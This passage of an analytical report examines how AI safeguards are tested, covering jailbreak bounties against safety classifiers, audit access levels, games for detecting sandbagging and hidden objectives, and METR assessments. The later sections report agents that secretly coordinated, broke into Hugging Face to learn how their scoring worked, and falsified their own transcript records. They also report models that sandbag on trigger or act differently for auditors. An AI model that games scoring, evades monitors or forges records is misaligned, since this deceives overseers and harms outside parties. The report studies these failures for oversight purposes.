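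Austin, Holmgreen and Williams added a third records program in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013). They concluded that the tools found "largely orthogonal" sets of flaws, meaning that the sets hardly overlapped.

Some of this may be due to how flaws were counted. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, ran the same four techniques on OpenMRS, a records program with almost four million lines of code, and merged alerts that pointed to the same flaw. The attack tools gave about 34 correct alerts for each distinct flaw. The researchers suspected that the earlier research had counted every alert separately. If the same ratio applied to Austin's attack tool, its 732 alerts would represent about 21 flaws, and static analysis would have found up to a quarter of them instead of less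 than 1 percent.

Even with the more careful counting, Elder and colleagues found little overlap.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 distinct flaws turned up under more than one technique, but static analysis accounts for most of this low overlap. The techniques that attacked the running software found 211 flaws between them, including all 30 that more than one technique found. Other techniques also found 26 of the 37 flaws that systematic testing found, so without it only 11 flaws would have been missed.

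Counting flaws also exaggerates the value of static analysis. It found 80 percent of all flaws but only 43 percent of the more severe ones, while exploratory testing found 18 percent of all flaws and half of the severe ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because static analysis used the source code, which the other techniques did not, and exploratory testing had 62 students, while a small team of researchers ran the tools.

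The most efficient technique also differed between the studies. In Austin's study, the attack tool found 22 flaws per hour of human effort in one program and 71 in the other, far more than any other technique. In the study by Elder and colleagues, attack tools had the lowest rate of the four techniques, at 0.55 flaws per hour, and exploratory testing had the highest, at 2.22. Differences in the studies' counting rules probably explain part of the reversal.

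Examining a system from the inside revealed very different flaws from attacking it from the outside, while the flaws found by two kinds of outside attack overlapped considerably. Internal red teams and bounty participants usually both attack an AI model through its inputs and outputs, so their findings may overlap too. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can read an AI model the way a static analysis tool reads code.

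### What bounties find and cost

In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson collected data in the winter of 2018–19 from two companies that host bounties for others, including 212 programmes on HackerOne. The average programme on HackerOne paid about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, 13 of them about critical flaws, so each valid report cost roughly $540. The yearly cost was more than the roughly $65,000 they estimated for hiring one more software engineer, but less than for hiring two.

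These figures don't show how many of the flaws a company's own staff would have found. A bounty open to thousands of people may still depend on a few dozen of them. The 100 most successful hunters on HackerOne had submitted more than half of its roughly 72,000 reports, and the top five almost a tenth. In a later thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, Walshe found that taking part was not viable for many hunters even in the short term.

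Paying more did not reliably bring more reports. Differences in average reward explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the number of reports between programmes. Pay may still have an effect, because companies that pay well may have already fixed their easy flaws, leaving fewer to report. New programmes often had a burst of reports and then settled to a steady rate, so the meaning of a month with few reports depends on the programme's age.

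AI has since made the number of reports even harder to interpret. Language models let people write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist, which somebody has to read. The maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 because poor AI-written reports had become a burden.

AI also finds real flaws. HIPAA Journal (2026) reports that an analysis by the security company AISLE led to 39 security advisories for OpenEMR in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of the program's total for that period. At least one of the flaws would have given a remote attacker access without a login. Austin also examined OpenEMR, but AISLE analysed a much later version, so its results do not show that the older techniques missed anything.

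### Anthropic's safeguards under repeated attack

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed record of outsiders attacking an AI safeguard. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, models trained to monitor conversations and block those that turn to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguard on most or all harmful questions in an area. Anthropic considers such a method more dangerous than a trick that works once, because a person trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions.

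*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first bounty, in which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

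The participants made progress, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. They also judged that many of the best submissions had exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the classifiers. One report seemed to answer every question, but this was because Anthropic had set up the system incorrectly, letting participants see some text after a classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed that error.

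The safeguard in this bounty was also far too strict for Anthropic to sell, since it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The result therefore showed that a very cautious system could withstand this group of people, but did not show that a usable system could.

Anthropic then opened an eight-question challenge to the public in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system, and four teams shared $55,000. One team got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a method HackerOne called borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks. The open crowd may not be the reason the public challenge found what the invited group missed, because the challenge also came later and used different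 questions.

Anthropic continued with invited rounds. One ended in May 2025, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says participants in that round would move on to a new one on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four versions of the safeguard. It counts an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

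| Safeguard | Model it protected | Queries from testers | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

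Human testers found universal attacks on the earliest of these systems that automated tests had missed. Sharma and colleagues had run a large set of known and new jailbreaks against a similar pair of classifiers focused on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. No single method in those tests answered all ten questions. The human testers later found four universal attacks on a system of the same design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The version and the questions had changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

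The number of high-risk attacks per query fell from each system to the next, but this is also less conclusive than it looks. If the production version were no better than the oldest system, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the last two systems, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Hunters then had less reason to submit an attack that answered six questions, which would lower the count of high-risk attacks even if the safeguards were no stronger.

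One comparison does involve the same safeguard. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers working outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's record of one group finding a serious flaw that another missed. Without knowing how many experts took part or how long they worked, we can't tell whether they were more skilled or just worked harder with better tools.

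### OpenAI's bounties and the government institutes

OpenAI's biology bounties had a similar aim but were more secretive. In July 2025 the company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers by combining methods. OpenAI made a similar offer for GPT-5 the following month. It chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

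Government testers have had much more access than bounty hunters. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. The institute's staff could use prototype safeguards and versions of the models that would not refuse harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time.

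OpenAI's own teams had also tested these systems, so the institutes evidently found flaws that internal testing had missed. The institutes differed from a bounty crowd in both skill and access, and the access may have been more useful. If so, a company could get some of the same benefit by giving its bounty hunters more information.

The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Both institutes also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but do not attribute particular findings to them, so it is unclear whether the institutes were among the experts who beat the two-stage system.

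### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Suppose *n* people each make one independent attempt to get past a safeguard, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

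For Anthropic's first bounty, with 183 active participants and no complete success, the bound is 3/183, or 1.6 percent per person. Measured by time, it is one success in about 1,600 hours. Even if we accept the assumptions, this is not very reassuring. At a success rate of 1.6 percent, we would expect five or six of the 339 people in the public challenge to succeed, so the universal jailbreak found there is consistent with the invited group's failure. A safeguard that one attacker in a thousand could beat would survive 183 attackers 83 percent of the time, but would probably fail if a thousand people tried.

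The assumptions are also wrong, and mostly make a safeguard look better than it is. People differ enormously in skill. If one potential participant in 200 can beat the safeguard half the time and the rest never can, the average success rate is only 0.25 percent, and a group of 183 people would find nothing 63 percent of the time. But anyone who hired one of those rare experts would have an even chance of getting through. The two-stage system may have been in roughly this position.

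Attempts are not independent either. Hunters read about the same methods, and some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks. If the 183 people in effect tried only 20 different approaches, the upper bound would be about 14 percent per approach instead of 1.6 percent per person. Counting queries worsens this problem, because most of them are small variations on an earlier attempt. Experts beat the two-stage system even though it had withstood 569,000 trials by that count.

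Bounty hunters will search longer for a larger reward. The one universal attack on Anthropic's single-classifier system took 100 hours. Someone who expected to spend that long for a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 would earn an average of $25 an hour, with a 90 percent chance of earning nothing. Many skilled people can do better elsewhere. A group that wanted a weapon would not base its effort on hourly pay. Anthropic also paid participants in its first bounty as soon as they got answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

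A bounty's scope affects what can be concluded when nobody claims it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The criticism is fair for the headline result, but Anthropic also paid for partial success in that bounty and published how far people got, so readers can see the gaps in the full results. If a company paid only for complete success and published only whether anyone had claimed the prize, a safeguard that failed on nine questions out of ten would look the same as one that never failed. Anthropic's continuing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* again asks for universal jailbreaks, so a lack of claims there would be weak evidence that no narrower ones exist.

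Secrecy can remove the information needed to make any inference. The rule of three requires *n*, but under an agreement like OpenAI's, only the company knows how many people tried, for how long and how close they came. Such an agreement also discourages researchers who want to publish their work, which makes *n* smaller. A working jailbreak for biological weapons should stay secret, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of participants or the hours they spent.

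Some features of a bounty make participants' failure to break a safeguard stronger evidence that it works. Anthropic told participants in its first bounty how the safeguard was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had met the standard and let them try again. A real attacker without expertise would have had neither advantage, so comparable people outside the bounty might have succeeded less often than the participants did.

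Planted flaws could test bounty hunters as well as a red team's scoring. For part of the bounty, a developer could secretly weaken the safeguard in a way it knew an expert could exploit, and count how many participants found the weakness. If most of them found it within a few days, their later failure to beat the full safeguard would be some evidence that the safeguard works.

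## What can an auditor conclude with deeper access?

The government institutes that broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had more access than bounty hunters usually get, and third-party auditors ask for even more. Each additional kind of access helps an auditor rule out another way a good test result could be misleading.

### Six kinds of access

To check the promise not to release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, an auditor with access only to the public product can ask it dangerous questions, as any customer could. If the product gives useful answers, the promise looks broken. If it refuses, the auditor learns little, because a cleverer prompt may still get a useful answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also points out that limits on how fast customers can send questions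 may leave too few answers for reliable statistics, and that an auditor who waits for the public product can find a danger only after release.

As a next step, developers can give auditors a version of the model without safeguards, one that they have not trained to refuse and whose classifiers are switched off. If even this version can't help a novice, the strength of the safeguards hardly matters. If it can, comparing it with the public product shows how much help the safeguards block. Some auditors can also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, which helps them tell a refusal from inability. A low score could still mean that the testers prompted the model poorly, or that it was "sandbagging" (hiding what it can do).

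Access to the model's internals helps with both problems. "Grey-box" access shows an auditor some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 100 times will miss it 99 percent of the time, but one who can see the probabilities could find it at once. "White-box" access lets an auditor see the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and train the model further. If training on a few examples of good answers raises the model's score sharply, it may have been performing below its ability. Developers have reason to be wary of giving such access, since Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design.

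Training records show how the model came to behave as it does. They can reveal, for instance, that the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions or used computing power on another model it never mentioned. Internal documents help rule out cherry-picking, because an auditor can compare all of the developer's test results with the published ones and see which results reached the people who approved the release.

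Staff interviews show whether people follow the written process. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." That is surely an exaggeration, since staff can be mistaken or loyal to their employer, and documents are one way to check what they say. But someone who worked on a release can tell an auditor which documents to read.

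All of this takes time, which auditors often lack. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access because evaluators need it to fix faulty tests and design new ones for the specific model.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the auditors looked. Six years after the toolbox report, Brundage and a mostly different group of co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). A level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the quality of the company, so a high-level audit could firmly establish that a company's safeguards are poor.

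| Level | Duration | Access, added to that of the level before | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; chains of thought and probabilities; a few documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety arguments and decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
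| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; accounts of computing power; any process or person | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of chips; visits at short notice | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new cyberattacks, which would not prove that it couldn't. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests and compare its decisions with its policies, which mainly helps them catch negligence. A company that set out to deceive its auditors would probably succeed at either level. At AAL-3, auditors might be able to rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

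In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible, but suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

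The higher levels depend more on the other four tools. An AAL-1 auditor does a little red teaming. An AAL-2 auditor does extensive red teaming, works from samples of the company's audit trail, and uses statistical "signatures" to help confirm that the audited model is the one customers are using. AAL-3 adds cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models. At AAL-4, hardware attests to the software it is running, whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power, and red teams attack the verification system itself. An AAL-4 audit therefore combines nearly all the tools under one auditor's direction, and it isn't feasible yet, partly because some of those tools aren't mature enough.

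Wider access also protects against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which auditors correctly assess the part they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Testing one model more thoroughly would not catch these errors. Auditors might approve a well-guarded public product while a version made for one customer has far weaker protections. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two harmless components might be dangerous together, or a thief might copy the model and run it without any safeguards.

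The paper appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, Brundage's institute, which works on standards for audits but does not plan to conduct any. According to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. One of its funders is an AI insurance company that would benefit from audits. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they know the work well but also have an interest in there being more of it.

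### Experiments with a known answer

After a real audit, nobody can be sure what the auditors missed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic organized such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access, since the successful teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it queries. This is encouraging but thin evidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the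 query-only team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show how much each helped.

A later game was much harder for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three performed at their real ability, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third was a small model padded to look like a large one, so its scores seemed too low.

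The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, while calling every model honest would have got three right. It suspected all three honest models and Oak, a sandbagger, and was "confident" that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, should be deployed.

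In the second phase the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, so its score rose only to two out of five. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging, but analysis after the game suggested that it would have worked.

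Access to activations had been of little use in the first phase. Probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms about honest models, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Training was more reliable, but it also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to a developer that only wants to know the most a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before a test to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it. They also warn that one team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates, and that models trained to respond to a trigger may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to.

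*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58 percent, used a second AI model to write many varied openings of texts and had the audited model continue them without the usual chat format.

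Tools that read the model's internals did worse than that, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one fairly easy group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with tougher training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

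Different tools also found different behaviours, much as different techniques did in medical records software. One tool gave the agent transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri. With these transcripts, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. An auditor would do better to investigate both with and without such transcripts. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of their tools.

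Auditors did best in the game where most of them could read the training data. Auditors in the sandbagging game couldn't read it, and neither could the agent in *AuditBench*. The games differed in too many other ways to prove that the data made auditors more successful, but the results are a reason for auditors to ask for training records as firmly as for model internals.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether access, data and computing power can substitute for one another by training detectors with different amounts of each. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. In spotting lies by large language models, a detector trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internals scored 0.90, and one trained on 100 conversations with one layer of activations scored 0.92. Using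 both the larger sample and the layer raised the score to 0.98. Adding more layers made almost no difference.

That suggests a company that won't expose its whole model could compromise by offering access to one layer and plenty of data. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more data often made this worse. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect should assume the lower figure.

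Another of their tests is more relevant to a dishonest developer. In it, the developer answered the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. When auditors saw only the model's final yes or no, detection stayed at 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to every layer raised it to about 0.69 on average, because a consistent set of internal numbers is harder to fake than a single answer. The models were tiny, with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial systems.

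*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) suggests that even complete records may not be enough. In the study, auditors read full transcripts of research projects, some of which a red-team researcher had sabotaged.

### METR's assessments

METR, a non-profit that studies how dangerous AI systems could become when they work on their own, has carried out some of the deepest outside assessments of real models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in August 2025, it had to check whether its results were reliable, because the model might have underperformed on purpose or written misleading reasoning. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review suggested that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it found many cases of cheating on tasks. METR then asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress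 Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that neither the test scores nor the review of the reasoning was misleading.

A checklist like this takes little effort and covers facts that outside testing could not establish, such as how a company trained its model. But the auditor has only the company's word for the answers, which puts this part of the evidence at AAL-1. The checklist is useful because it commits the company to specific statements that a later auditor or a court could show to be false.

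The conclusion also depended on circumstances that could change. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR judged it a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, with no critical changes to its design or training incentives, and did not start its assessment again. It estimated that the new model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

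METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined what the companies' most capable models could do in February and March, including models the public could not use, rather than testing one model before its release. The companies answered questionnaires, described how their staff used AI agents and privately reported incidents of misbehaviour. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's systems.

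According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

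METR thought that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably work, because the models needed that reasoning for hard tasks. It based this view mainly on a combination of access and testing. Confidential information about the models' design showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and tests on four benchmarks measured how they performed without written reasoning. METR also had to trust the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks tested the company's monitoring directly and found weaknesses in it.

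Deeper access has also led METR to disagree with a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In a second review, which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Someone who had read only Anthropic's public report would have had little basis for either judgement.

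Readers must take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did this to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on them. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure what it meant.

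OpenAI's terms gave readers less protection. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received a version of the model without guardrails, its raw chain of thought and updated answers to the *Frontier Risk Report* questionnaire, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers can at least see from a marked redaction that something is missing, but they can't tell what an earlier draft contained if a company can approve or reject the whole text.

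Access grew again in the autumn, when Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but wrote that they fell short of that promise. Employee-level access goes well beyond AAL-1, but AAL-2 also requires months of work and evidence from across the company.

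### Can auditors keep up?

Critics doubt that auditors can work fast enough for their findings to be useful. A finding about an AI system can become misleading within days, because the developer may update the model, add a tool or change a filter. METR's report in May described models from February and March. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that METR later investigated. Skilled people are also scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and AI companies can usually pay these people more than auditors can.

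Brundage and colleagues reply that auditing should be continuous, with some checks running more often than others. Auditors would periodically examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth, since these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the system's behavior for daily changes. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. METR did a simple version of this by hand for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

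This addresses the problem of stale findings well, but it doesn't help auditors whose tests no longer work. Software can report that a model has changed, but auditors still need a test difficult enough to measure the new one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure. An auditor without a difficult enough test can honestly report only that the old conclusion has lapsed. Whether the developer then has to wait for a new one depends on its commitments and the law.

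Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who appeared to be asking. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer did. An auditor using an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than customers get, and would have good reason to also keep testing the public product from an ordinary account.

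## Can outside investigators rely on a developer's records?

Audit trails matter most after an incident, when investigators must work out what happened from the records the developer kept. One example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began exchanging messages, and hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

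OpenAI and Anthropic both had evidence of incidents involving their models long before they understood it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. According to the company's longer technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but on-call responders advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

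### Six days at OpenAI

METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

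The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought, as their other main set of records. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators searched them with AI agents and then read selected passages themselves.

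Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer might have been more independent.

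About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would work.

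OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and details of how often the agents' working environments had reset. METR marked these gaps and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

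### What the outsiders added

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day as METR's 91-page one. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI gave more detail on which systems the agents had compromised, which warnings its staff had missed and how it planned to improve security, while METR gave more on how the agents behaved.

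For example, OpenAI quoted several agents that refused to take part in the attack. METR showed that such refusals were unusual. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

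The two accounts also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how it worked. According to an AI classifier, about 60 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time mainly wanted information about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels in detail. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI's shorter summary also describes the agents' preoccupation with scoring. It still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that already have them.

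### Records the agents had falsified

METR found that agents had falsified some of the records, its most worrying finding for anyone who relies on audit trails. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained a false entry, where the recorded command or its result was not the real one.

The investigators' first search for deception had missed this tampering. They found some examples while following up a later search, then had the AI agents check every transcript for more. The false entries were easy to recognize once someone looked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused instead returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately. In its chain of thought, the agent then noted excitedly that the fake had worked. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, so it could reveal false entries elsewhere in the transcript.

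All the false entries METR found were small experiments. But the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher. A more skilful forgery would also be harder to find. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scoring system, and only rarely that they wanted to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that did want to deceive people could use the same ability.

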